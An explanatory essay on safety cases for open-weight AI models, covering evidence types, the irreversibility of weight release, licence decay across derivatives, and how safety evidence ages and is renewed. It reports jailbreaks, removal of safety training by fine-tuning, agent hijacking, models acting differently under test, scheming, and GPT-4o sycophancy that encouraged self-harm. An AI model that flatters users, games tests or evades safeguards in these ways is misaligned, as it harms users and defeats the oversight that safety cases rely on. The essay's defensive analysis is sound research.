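# Safety evidence for open-weight AI models when release cannot be undone

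## Safety cases, their three kinds of evidence, and what it means to publish weights

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Many of the best-known commercial models are instead served models, which stay on their provider's computers and are reached through an app or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send them requests. Developers of both kinds back their safety claims with tests run before release. The provider of a served model can keep testing and repairing it afterwards, whereas publishing weights is in practice irreversible. The same test result can therefore support a safety claim more strongly in one case than in the other, and how strongly depends on what kind of evidence it is.

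### Weights and further training

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, set during training. The developer has the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. The developer ends up with a file of numbers. Nobody wrote the model's knowledge of chemistry into that file by hand, and researchers mostly learn what the file contains by running the model and observing its behavior.

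Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review prepared for governments. Fine-tuning is far cheaper. It means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to a purpose such as legal drafting or medical note-taking. Developers also fine-tune their own models before release, and much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from this stage. Fine-tuning makes refusals more frequent if the examples show refusal, and rarer if they show compliance.

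Bengio and colleagues lay out seven degrees of access to a model, from models that no outsider can touch, through models that people can use only in an app, to models released with weights, data and code and no restrictions on use. One of the middle degrees is fine-tuning through an API. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 this way, but the altered model still runs on the provider's side. Customers can therefore fine-tune some served models as well as open-weight ones, but the provider of a served model keeps the weights file.

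Most publicly released models called "open source" are open-weight only, because their developers publish neither the training data nor the training code. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are examples, and Meta's licence also adds conditions that open-source software normally lacks. Without the training data, an outsider who has the weights can run almost any test on the model but cannot directly check a developer's claim to have removed dangerous biology from that data.

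### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The method comes from engineering. The British nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and other industries with dangerous machinery adopted it later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a case into four parts: the objective, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The objective has to be an outcome, such as a permitted yearly probability of an accident that kills a thousand people, rather than a procedure, such as testing the model with the latest methods. The system is presumed unsafe at the start, and the developer has to argue that it is safe enough.

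The literature on safety cases for AI is young. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorted the possible arguments into the categories that most later work uses. The UK government's AI Security Institute then turned to worked examples, and its own *Safety Cases* page lists five publications between December 2024 and June 2025. Among them, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a full argument about protection from malicious users.

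It is hard to say whether safety cases make systems safer. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think well of them, and critics have long complained that they create false assurance. A more modest benefit seems secure, which is that a developer who writes one has to state what must be true for the conclusion to hold, and so what would overturn it. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to list the conditions that would overturn the conclusion, which they call "defeaters", following engineering usage.

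### One claim and three ways to support it

A safety case might claim that a model will not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the first *International AI Safety Report*, record that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models because their pre-release testing could not rule out such help. The same update estimates that open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed models in capability. If that gap holds, developers who publish weights will have to assess the same claim soon after closed developers do.

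The words "novice" and "materially" need pinning down. The 2025 case by Clymer and colleagues takes a novice to be someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and counts as an attempt only an effort of more than two weeks. Material help is then a difference between two risks, the risk with the model available minus the risk without it, where each risk has the form

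R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how much time t attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after that much time. The AI model affects p(t), because good help raises the chance of success for the same month of work. The claim is true if the difference stays below a threshold the developer set beforehand. The paper describes this as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the numbers it produces should not be taken at face value. It is useful for showing where different kinds of evidence bear on the claim.

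Clymer and colleagues (2024) introduce the main kinds of safety evidence for AI by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who cannot walk (capability-limit evidence), may be in jail (safeguard evidence), or may be someone who does not steal (disposition evidence). They add a fourth answer, that the head of the security firm vouches for the diamond's safety, as a future AI adviser might vouch for another system. But someone would first have to show that the adviser is competent and honest, which again requires evidence about what a model can do and how it is inclined to behave.

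Capability-limit evidence is evidence that the model cannot do the dangerous task well enough to matter. In the formula, p(t) is nearly the same with the model as without it, even if the model answers every question. Developers cannot responsibly test this by asking novices to build a weapon, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer exercises meant to track the same ability. The 2024 paper gives the example of a set of questions related to bioweapons development, with 50% accuracy as the threshold. Testers ask the questions, then fine-tune the model on worked demonstrations and ask again, in case the first prompts failed to draw out an ability it already had.

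If the model still fails, the developer's argument depends on four assumptions. Failure on the proxy tasks must imply failure on the real one, the fine-tuning must have drawn out whatever ability the model had, the testers must have thought of roughly the strategies that attackers would, and the model must remain incapable while people use and modify it. The simplest way to undermine the argument is to show that the model can perform the proxy tasks with prompts, tools or extra training within an attacker's means. That would not prove that the model helps novices make weapons, but it would remove the reason for believing that it does not. A controlled trial could refute the claim more directly, if novices with the model did much better on a harmless laboratory exercise than novices without it. Clymer and colleagues point out that one success is enough to show that a model has an ability,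 while a failure is evidence of inability only to the extent that the testers tried hard and well.

Safeguard evidence starts from the opposite admission. The 2025 case assumes that the model without its protections would give meaningful help, and argues that the protections keep novices from getting it. Its hypothetical developer trains the model to refuse, runs automatic classifiers over requests and answers, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reports of jailbreaks (inputs that get round the protections) and patches the holes every 24 hours. To measure all this the developer pays a red team, people who play the attacker, to get a set of dangerous questions answered, and records how long it takes them. Write E(r) for the time spent on evasion in order to get r answers, and Q for the number of answers per unit of time that a novice would get from the unprotected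 model. Then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

A novice facing the safeguards gets as far as a novice without them, but later, by the amount E(r). If the delay is long enough, most attackers give up first. If E(r) falls to nearly zero, the protected model is as dangerous as the unprotected one. A universal jailbreak, meaning a way around the safeguards that takes little effort and works on request after request, would therefore refute the argument even if the model's abilities had not changed.

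Disposition evidence concerns how a model tends to behave of its own accord. For example, if a novice gives the model a vague biology project and lets it plan the work, whether it proposes a dangerous step that nobody asked for depends on its disposition. To support a claim about disposition, testers observe the model in a wide range of situations, look for violations of a stated property, such as following the developer's rules, and argue that the property will persist in use. Even the safeguards case needs some disposition evidence, because its test results mean little unless the model behaves the same way in tests as it will with real users.

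A clear violation in ordinary use would refute a disposition claim. So would good evidence that the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, and the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues thought that conservative arguments of this type would need fundamental research advances before they could cover advanced systems. Disposition evidence therefore seems better suited to supporting the weapons claim than to serving as its main basis.

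Refusal training doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The 2024 paper counts robustness to jailbreaks as a form of trustworthiness, which would make it a disposition, while the 2025 case lists refusal training among the safeguards. For questions of misuse, it is better to treat it as a safeguard, because developers train refusals to stop users from getting certain outputs, and the natural measure of a refusal is how much effort a determined user needs to get past it.

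### How long the claim has to hold

Only some of these arguments require the weights to be secure. The 2024 paper lists secure weights as a prerequisite for control and trustworthiness arguments, which rest on safeguards and dispositions. It lists no such prerequisite for inability arguments, where testers assume from the start that the system is unrestricted (for example, "open-sourced"). The 2025 safeguards case likewise ends with a claim that the protections will stay in place for the whole deployment, partly on the grounds that nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That assumption is reasonable for a served model but not for one that anyone can download and retrain.

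Capability-limit evidence is to a large extent the natural choice for a developer who wants to publish weights, but it must show that the model will stay incapable after others have modified it. Clymer and colleagues see two ways to support that claim. The developer can monitor the model's abilities after deployment, or forecast how far those abilities could rise and show a comfortable margin. Monitoring, in their account, again requires secure weights, so a developer who has published them can use only the forecast.

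The literature gives safety cases a lifespan. Clymer and colleagues define a "deployment window", the period for which the argument is meant to hold, and would require a reassessment before anyone extends it. Buhl and colleagues want the scope of a case to specify whether the developer will release the weights and how long the case is valid, for instance two years. Their sketch of a case includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (software built around a model to make it more capable), plus an allowance for additional training. Once the buffer is used up, the developer must prepare a new case.

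Feakins and colleagues think that work on AI safety cases still concentrates too much on the decision to deploy. They argue that in aerospace, an engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, with testing only one step among many, whereas AI developers tend to argue that a model is safe because they looked for problems at the end and found none. This criticism is a little unfair to work that does call for monitoring and revision after release. It has more force for open-weight models, because monitoring and revision help only if someone can act on what they reveal. Goemans and colleagues briefly note that nobody can effectively take an open-source system offline once copies are in circulation. They write that its safety case may therefore need more foresight and a more future-proof treatment of risk, but do not specify how much more.

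A developer writes a safety case from the evidence available at the time, but the claim about the novice and the weapon has to remain true for as long as anyone uses a copy of the model. An open release raises the questions of how much of the original evidence will still support the claim after one year or three, and how much more evidence a developer should therefore have before publishing the weights.

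## What a developer can and cannot do once weights are public

Publishing weights is irreversible in the sense that nobody can recall a downloaded file. But a developer who finds a problem after release might want to observe how people use the model, repair the copies users already have, cut off particular users, or withdraw the model altogether. An open release is irreversible to the extent that the developer loses these four powers, and it can lose some more completely than others.

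Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, give a longer list of what a host can do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. All of these fit under the four powers. Toh and Jain add that a download removes the host's powers only over that particular copy. Irreversibility therefore applies mainly to copies, and a developer that publishes weights and also runs the model as a service keeps every power over the service.

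### The four powers

The provider of a served model receives every request, so it can keep logs, check identities and search for signs of misuse, but its view is still incomplete. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists difficulties in monitoring, drawn from three workshops and 87 papers. It cites earlier findings that logs do not show what a user intended, and that developers often do not know how people use their model unless the company that built a product on it monitors that use and reports it to them.

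A developer receives no data from someone who runs its downloaded weights. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a government can run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on classified networks with no outside connection, no relationship with OpenAI and no usage policy to negotiate. This independence is one of the attractions of open weights, but people with harmful purposes have it too. The developer can still see download counts, public derivatives and whatever users choose to report. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, suggests that developers can also use patterns of abuse on comparable served models to infer what people may be doing with downloaded ones. These signals might reveal a type of misuse, but they will rarely identify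 the person responsible.

Open weights make it easier to learn about a model. Tse and colleagues note that outside researchers can audit it for flaws and compare its behavior with the developer's claims. The developer of an open-weight model may well hear of a flaw sooner than the developer of a closed model would, but have less idea whether anyone is exploiting it.

A provider that hosts a model can repair it by changing the weights or the filters around them, and every user's next request goes to the repaired system. After an open release, the developer can publish a corrected file, but each user decides whether to switch. Developers can also publish content filters alongside the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes these filters as valuable, but anyone who runs the model can trivially disable them.

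A provider that hosts a model can cut off particular users by suspending their accounts, although some will return under another name. The developer has no technical way to stop someone from using a copy they have downloaded. It may have a legal claim against someone who breaks the licence, but to pursue it the developer has to know who that person is and what they did.

Finally, the provider can withdraw a served model by switching it off. Users keep the answers they already have but get no new ones. The developer of an open-weight model can only stop offering the file, and existing copies keep working. One NIST workshop attendee said, "Open-weight models are harder to monitor and impossible to retract." The remark is not a NIST finding, but it is accurate for copies already downloaded.

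### Two OpenAI releases

Casper and colleagues illustrate the last point with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a served model. After the release, outside evaluators found that the model was excessively sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users too readily, and that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to a previous version. In August 2025, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could not have reversed that release in the same way.

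The comparison is partly hypothetical because it does not involve a similar flaw in gpt-oss-120b. The download figure also overstates the number of holders, since one person or automated system can download the same file many times. The rollback worked because OpenAI controlled every copy of GPT-4o that users depended on and still had an earlier version to restore. It did not need to know which users had received bad advice or persuade any of them to accept the change. To fix a similar flaw in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI would have had to publish a better version and hope that people adopted it.

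The GPT-4o case also shows that testing before release can miss problems. OpenAI learned of the problem only after the public had the model, and could act on it because of the control it still had over the model. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that developers have difficulty monitoring open-weight models after release. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the Code therefore encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

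### Corrected versions and removal from platforms

Releasing a corrected version of a model is a much better remedy for accidents than for misuse, because users decide whether to switch to it. A company that runs a customer-service product has good reason to replace a model that gives its customers harmful advice, but someone who uses the model to write malware has no reason to replace it with a version that refuses.

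Fixes work unevenly even for accidental flaws. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few open models, a flaw in one model spreads to all the applications built on it, and a fix reaches only the developers who adopt it. Correcting a model does not change its derivatives, so the maker of a derivative has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected version or find another way to transfer the fix. That maker may have stopped maintaining the derivative long ago.

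The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends both removing a harmful model and replacing it with a safer one. Halting downloads slows the harmful model's spread, and a safer successor makes it obsolete sooner. This seems right, and it is the closest an open-weight developer can get to a rollback, but its effect depends heavily on speed. If the developer finds the problem on the first day, removing the model from the main platforms might prevent most downloads. After a year, removal would prevent few, and other users may have uploaded copies elsewhere.

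Removing the original also leaves its derivatives in place. Platforms would have to find these among millions of models, and Casper and colleagues report that Hugging Face and similar sites can struggle to identify and remove even models that violate their existing content policies. Tse and colleagues nevertheless regard hosting platforms and downstream deployers as the main remaining points of control, where someone could still check identities or monitor use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open-weight models, on its own, moves the security problem to places that are less visible and harder to govern. If this applies to removal, a platform that takes a model down may deter casual users but lose sight of determined ones. This is a drawback of removal, but it does not show that leaving the model up would be safer.

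### Licences

A licence can forbid particular uses, but some developers doubt that this restores the power to cut off users. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the project chose Apache 2.0 because people who intend to misuse a model may not comply with its licence, while restrictions can substantially constrain responsible users. Apache 2.0 is a standard licence that permits use, modification and redistribution for any purpose. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a compromise in which the weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, but the download is gated and records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. The developer then has some record of who downloaded the weights from that page, but not of who received them from someone else.

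Other licences restrict harmful uses and require derivatives to carry the same restrictions. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether these terms survive in practice on Hugging Face. They collected records of 2,142,823 public repositories in October 2025 and extracted about a million links between models and their derivatives. They then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, following them through up to ten steps such as fine-tuning, merging with another model, or compression.

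The visible restrictions disappeared quickly. If S(h) is the share of descendants h steps from the original that still show a use restriction, the fitted curve is roughly

S(h) = 2^(−h/1.31)

which gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. The reason is that a derivative inherits its parent's abilities through the weights, but inherits the licence terms only if the person who uploads it restates them.

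Xu and colleagues also asked how often the public record is sufficient to decide which terms apply to a model. It was sufficient for 38% of direct descendants. The share varied somewhat over the next few steps and was only 9% at the seventh, which they call the "governance horizon" because the share there falls below their chosen threshold of 20%. The record is already insufficient for most direct descendants, so the name is slightly misleading in suggesting that auditors can manage reasonably well for six generations.

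Openness itself does not seem to be the cause. Xu and colleagues also examined Python software packages, which list their dependencies in a form that computers can read. Among packages that depend on strictly licensed ones, licence restrictiveness fell by more than half over two steps and then roughly levelled off. This suggests that better records could help with models too. But in simulations, a rule that passed the parent's terms to derivatives did not move the horizon when platforms enforced it on fewer than half of the models with missing terms. Many model families have no stated terms anywhere upstream, so their derivatives have nothing to inherit. Requiring a declaration for every model, with a restrictive default where there was nothing to inherit, moved the average horizon to 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and 19.8 at 75%.

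These results concern what an auditor can establish from public information on one platform at one time. Xu and colleagues stress that a legal obligation still applies when someone forgets to copy it. But even with a complete record of licences, an auditor would know only what users had agreed to. That agreement matters only if someone checks compliance, and Rao and colleagues list minimal tracking of terms-of-service violations as a gap in current monitoring. Licences are probably most useful for companies that want to stay within the law and least useful against a novice trying to build a weapon.

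### Tracing derivatives

Casper and colleagues describe two main ways to trace a model's origin from the model itself, without relying on what its uploader declares. A developer can watermark the weights before release by adding a statistical signature or training in an unusual behavior that identifies the model later. If there is no watermark, researchers can use heritage inference, which compares the weights of different models to work out which descended from which.

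Watermarking and heritage inference, which traces a model's origin, both have serious limits. Tests suggest that watermarks meant to identify a model's text can become undetectable after common modifications, including fine-tuning, merging and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory). Heritage inference can take little compute for a single pair of models, but mapping all the models on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. Existing methods also handle merged models poorly, as well as distillation, where a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an old one. Tracing is even harder when someone actively hides a model's origin.

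The AI Security Institute compares tools for tracing a model's derivatives to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though criminals can evade it. The comparison is fair, since tracing could help a platform find public derivatives of a model it has decided to remove, or help investigators after an incident. But it restores only some of the developer's ability to observe, because it works only on models that somebody can obtain and examine, which excludes private copies on private machines.

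### Some hard cases

If a thief copies the weights of a served model, the provider keeps all four powers over its own service but has none over the stolen copy. Theft is thus irreversible in the same way as publication, even though the developer never decided to release anything. Unlike published weights, the stolen copy may have a single holder, whom the police could conceivably find, but this difference disappears if the thief posts the file publicly. It makes sense that Clymer and colleagues require secure weights for arguments from safeguards, because a served model is reversible only as long as its provider holds all the copies.

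Like open release, a fine-tuning service lets customers change a model's behavior. Toh and Jain acknowledge that researchers have used such a service to remove a closed model's safety training, but they maintain that the provider can detect this kind of attack and revoke access, which it could not do with open weights. Their claim about detection is somewhat optimistic, since Casper and colleagues list the reliable detection of disguised harmful training data as an unsolved problem. Revocation is more certain, because the provider still holds the altered model and can delete it once it learns of the problem. A fine-tuning service therefore weakens the provider's ability to observe misuse but leaves its other powers largely intact.

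The largest open-weight models are too big for most people to run themselves. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary computer. Tse and colleagues argue that the computing power and expertise needed to run and fine-tune the largest models concentrate the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. Most other people will use such a model through a hosting company, which can log requests, ban customers and stop offering the model. The developer can ask the host to take these steps but cannot compel it to, and a customer whom one host bans may find another that is less careful. The size barrier is also likely to shrink as people compress the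 model and hardware improves, and a single capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

If an old open-weight model has better successors that are equally free, most users will have left it without any action by the developer. The developer still cannot control the remaining copies, but for an ordinary flaw this hardly matters, because few people encounter it. But popularity is a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse, because someone who needs a particular dangerous ability will look for a model that has it, and one surviving copy is enough. A provider that offers a model only through its own service can avoid this problem by retiring the model and keeping the weights secure.

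### What sets the degree of irreversibility

How irreversible a release is depends on how many independent people hold copies, how difficult the model is to run, how many users rely on hosts that would cooperate with the developer, and how quickly someone notices the problem. A very large model that the developer withdraws within hours is much closer to a served model than a small model that has circulated for a year.

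How far a release can be reversed also depends on whether the people who hold copies want the problem fixed. If an open-weight model turned out to be as sycophantic as the GPT-4o update, the developer might repair most of the damage by releasing a corrected version and getting a few hosts to cooperate, because hardly anyone would insist on keeping the flaw. If the model turned out to help novices make biological weapons, the same measures could reach nearly every user and still miss the few who would use it for that purpose, so the release could be almost completely irreversible with respect to that problem.

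## How safety evidence ages, and how a served model's evidence is renewed

A developer tests a model once and then relies on the result for months or years. During that time the result supports the safety claim less and less, even if the testers made no mistakes. This loss is evidence decay. To define it, let E be a test result from the day of release, and let C(t) be the statement that the safety claim is true at time t after release. Then

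decay(t) = P(C(0) | E) − P(C(t) | E)

which is the fall in the probability of the claim for someone who knows only the old result. To take invented figures, suppose a developer is 95% sure at release that its safeguards keep novices from getting dangerous help. If it would be only 60% sure a year later, with nothing new to go on, the evidence has decayed by 35 percentage points.

If the testers discover a scoring error, they should lower their estimate for the day of release as well, so this is a correction rather than decay. A new jailbreak counts as decay, even though the prompt would often have worked on the first day had anyone known it. The claim is about what novices can actually get from the model, which depends on the methods people have found, so it was true until somebody found the prompt.

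### Why an old result loses force

Evidence can decay because the model changes, because attackers or their tools improve, or because the surrounding world changes.

For a served model, the provider makes many of the changes itself. The UK AI Security Institute treats significant changes after deployment as a reason to test again. Its examples include web search, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and a new fine-tuning service. Some of these change what the system can do without changing the weights.

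*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a published case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend, because it lacked sufficient stealth and situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances). Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. They note that stealth and situational awareness both depend on abilities that also make a product more useful, such as planning and modelling what other people think. Until the next assessment, the company would therefore be working to build abilities whose absence its safety case relied on. The reviewers also sketched the deployed system as eleven components, including memory, tools and human reviewers, and found that DeepMind's evaluations tested only the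 language model, so a change to any of the other ten could weaken the conclusion without changing the test scores.

Attackers can improve while the model stays the same. The Institute's list of reasons to retest includes new software for running models as agents and new ways to draw out abilities or get round safeguards. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues describe a crowd-sourced exercise that produced more than 60,000 successful prompt injections, which are inputs designed to circumvent a model's safeguards. They also collect developers' figures showing that attackers with ten attempts succeed about half the time. That rate has been falling across successive models, each tested shortly after release. This is encouraging because it shows that newer models start out somewhat stronger, but it doesn't measure how well any one model resists attacks as it ages.

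Changes in the world around a model are the easiest to overlook. Clymer and colleagues note that the steps of an attack that involve no AI may get easier over time. A model that gives a novice too little help to matter one year might give enough a few years later if laboratory work has become simpler. Changes in the world can also strengthen a safety claim. Better defences, which Clymer and colleagues discuss as societal robustness, reduce the chance of a successful attack or the damage from one.

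Human oversight of a model can also weaken over time. The reviewers of the DeepMind case describe staff gradually giving a model more autonomy and checking its output less as it builds up a record of good work. DeepMind's argument partly assumed that human oversight would remain effective. That assumption could fail even if the model behaved perfectly and no one attacked it.

### Expiry dates and triggers

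The simplest way to handle ageing safety evidence is to give it an expiry date. DeepMind's safety case was meant to cover "immediate successors" of the tested models within four months. The reviewers object that this limit is informal and has no measurable criteria. They write that even a well-constructed case "degrades silently" without some such mechanism, and they want developers to state the model versions, deployment settings and capability levels a case covers, and the events that require a new assessment.

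The criticism of fixed expiry dates seems right, because safety evidence does not weaken at a steady rate. One published jailbreak can invalidate the evidence for a safeguard within hours, while six uneventful months may weaken it very little. A list of events that trigger a review handles this better than a date, but it works only when somebody notices the event, so an expiry date is a reasonable backstop.

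The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* treats reassessment as part of the original evidence, so a developer should have a plan for regular retesting before it decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. It also has a separate category, maintenance safeguards, for measures that keep the other protections effective over time. A provider with excellent filters but no way to update them would lack maintenance safeguards from the first day.

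### The renewal loop

The provider of a served model can keep its evidence current by repeatedly monitoring use, having a red team attack the safeguards, detecting and repairing failures, testing again and revising the safety case. Clymer and colleagues work through this cycle for a hypothetical developer in their 2025 safety case.

Monitoring and red-teaming both continue throughout the deployment. The red-team members look for vulnerabilities with the same resources a novice attacker would have. They can spend months on it, follow social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets. People get bored, though, and employees who own shares in the company may not want to find a reason to delay a product. The hypothetical developer therefore hires contractors without shares, pays them a bonus for breaking the safeguards, and drops those who do much worse than the others.

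Reports from outsiders also help with detection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute see public disclosure programmes as a way to keep safeguards effective after deployment. They warn that sorting and managing the reports can take considerable effort, and that a developer needs sound basic security before starting a programme.

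Developers can fix a flaw quickly when someone gives them a working demonstration of it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a way into ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with instructions that hijacked the agent, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI reports that it fixed the weaknesses within one business day. SecurityWeek describes another flaw in an OpenAI agent product, which let an attacker set up a hidden agent and send it orders by email. The security company Zenity disclosed it on June 4, and OpenAI had fixed it by June 8. Both were security flaws in agent products, so these repair times are weak evidence of how long it takes to repair a model that has started answering questions about weapons. The times are also counted from when each flaw was reported, and attackers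 could have used either flaw before then.

Anthropic's served model Fable 5 underwent a much more disruptive repair in June 2026. Anthropic says government, private and internal testers had attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The US government nevertheless imposed a ban, which The Decoder reports was a response to a jailbreak and lasted two weeks. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. It brought Fable 5 back worldwide on July 1 with a newly trained filter, which blocks the requests at issue but also rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

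A model with no universal jailbreak can still have a narrower one, so the testers may have been right even though the government considered the safeguards inadequate. The repair also had drawbacks, since everyone lost access to the model for a time and those who regained it got a slightly less useful version. But the provider could stop all use while it worked on the problem.

After a repair, the developer has to check that it worked, but retesting is difficult for two reasons. Red-team members who keep attacking the same set of dangerous questions will eventually know the answers, which makes it hard to judge whether they got them from the model. And if the developer trains its safeguards on everything the red team tries, the safeguards may improve only against the red team. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe therefore trains on red-team attacks only through the ordinary patching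 process, as it would with attacks from real users.

The new results then go into the safety case. The developer recalculates the risk and, if it expects the risk to pass the threshold, has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues admit that one month is arbitrary, but they offer a way to check whether it is short enough. They simulate many deployments in which novices begin their attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak appears on a chosen day. From then on, each novice continues from their current stage as fast as if the model had no protection. In their example, the risk passes the threshold three months after the jailbreak and later levels off at a higher value. The three months depend on invented parameters, but a delay is plausible because a slow project needs time to benefit from better help.

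Because of this delay, the developer has much less to predict. The developer must show that the risk is acceptable now, that it would stay acceptable for another month even if the safeguards failed completely today, and that the developer can act within that month. By renewing this argument, the developer can cover a deployment of any length without forecasting much more than a month ahead. With published weights, nobody can restrict access at the end of the month, so the simulated risk would continue past the threshold to the higher level. The developer would need a forecast covering the whole time people use the model.

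### Dynamic safety cases

Engineers developed continually revised safety cases before anyone applied them to language models. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits Denney, Pai and Habli with the term "dynamic safety case", for a method of assuring safety throughout a system's life. Researchers working on autonomous systems have since stressed that designers base the first version on assumptions about the world and have to correct it with real-world data. UL 4600, a standard for such systems, requires safety performance indicators, measurements chosen to reveal possible violations of the claims in a safety case. The provider of a served language model could, for instance, track how many hours its red team needs to get a dangerous answer, and treat a fall below some level as a sign that the claim about its safeguards has failed.

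Cârlan and colleagues applied the method to advanced AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), they proposed a partly automated system that links the claims in a case to live measurements, with developers revising the case as the model and its surroundings change. They demonstrated it on a template about hacking.

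*A Structured Approach* adds a pattern for arguing that a system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. The developer shows that it followed its change procedure, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety benchmarks, and that the indicators remain within limits it set in advance. It also records who approved the revised case.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss small losses that add up. Suppose a red team needs 100 hours to break the first version, each update cuts that time by 5%, and the tests are too noisy to detect so small a change. After ten updates, the red team would need only about 60 hours, even though every update had passed. The fixed limits on the indicators therefore matter more than the comparisons between versions, provided the developer does not relax them.

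### Knowledge and protection

Retesting a model gives people an up-to-date reason to believe or reject a safety claim about it, while repairing the model makes the claim true again after it has become false. The provider of a served model can do both. After an open release, the developer loses the power to repair every copy, along with its other powers over them. People can still retest the model, and the release makes up-to-date evidence easier to get in some ways.

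*A Structured Approach* contrasts AI systems, which developers keep changing, with aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification. A published weights file also stays fixed, and anyone can check that their copy matches the original by comparing the files' digital fingerprints. A served model, however, may change while its name stays the same. If researchers test it in the autumn and get a different result in the spring, they may be unable to tell whether the model changed or their test was unreliable.

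Outsiders can test released weights themselves. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release made independent safety research possible on a model close to the leading ones. Researchers can also retest the same weights years later with better methods, which outsiders can't do with a served model once its provider has retired it.

If a safety claim about an open-weight model is true and people keep testing the model, the evidence for the claim can grow stronger over time. Suppose a team in 2029 applies the best methods of the day to a model released in 2026 and still cannot get it to do a dangerous task. People would then have a stronger reason to believe that the model lacks the ability than they had at release, because the new team tried attacks that the original testers did not know about.

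If the retest succeeds in drawing out the ability, knowledge has improved just as much, but the safety claim is now known to be false and nobody can make it true again for the copies in circulation. The discovery is still useful because the developer can hold back its next release, hosting companies can drop the model, and suppliers of dangerous materials can check their customers more carefully. These steps may reduce the harm, but they don't restore the safeguard or remove the ability.

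Testing the original file doesn't show what private copies exist or how they are used. The right to test a model also doesn't oblige anyone to do it. The provider of a served model has a reason to retest it, because it has customers and a reputation to protect, but an old open-weight model may have nobody who feels responsible for checking it again.

### How much repair matters

An example with invented figures illustrates how much the lack of repair could matter for safeguards. Suppose people find a way through a model's safeguards four times a year on average, and the provider of a served model takes a week on average to close each one. A model counts as exposed while a known way through remains open.

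Let λ be the number of breaks per year and τ the average time, in years, from a break to its repair. The served model goes through a repeating cycle, intact for an average of 1/λ years and then exposed for an average of τ years. The share of time it spends exposed is

τ / (1/λ + τ) = λτ / (1 + λτ)

With λ = 4 and τ = 1/52 this comes to about 7%, or some 11 weeks in three years.

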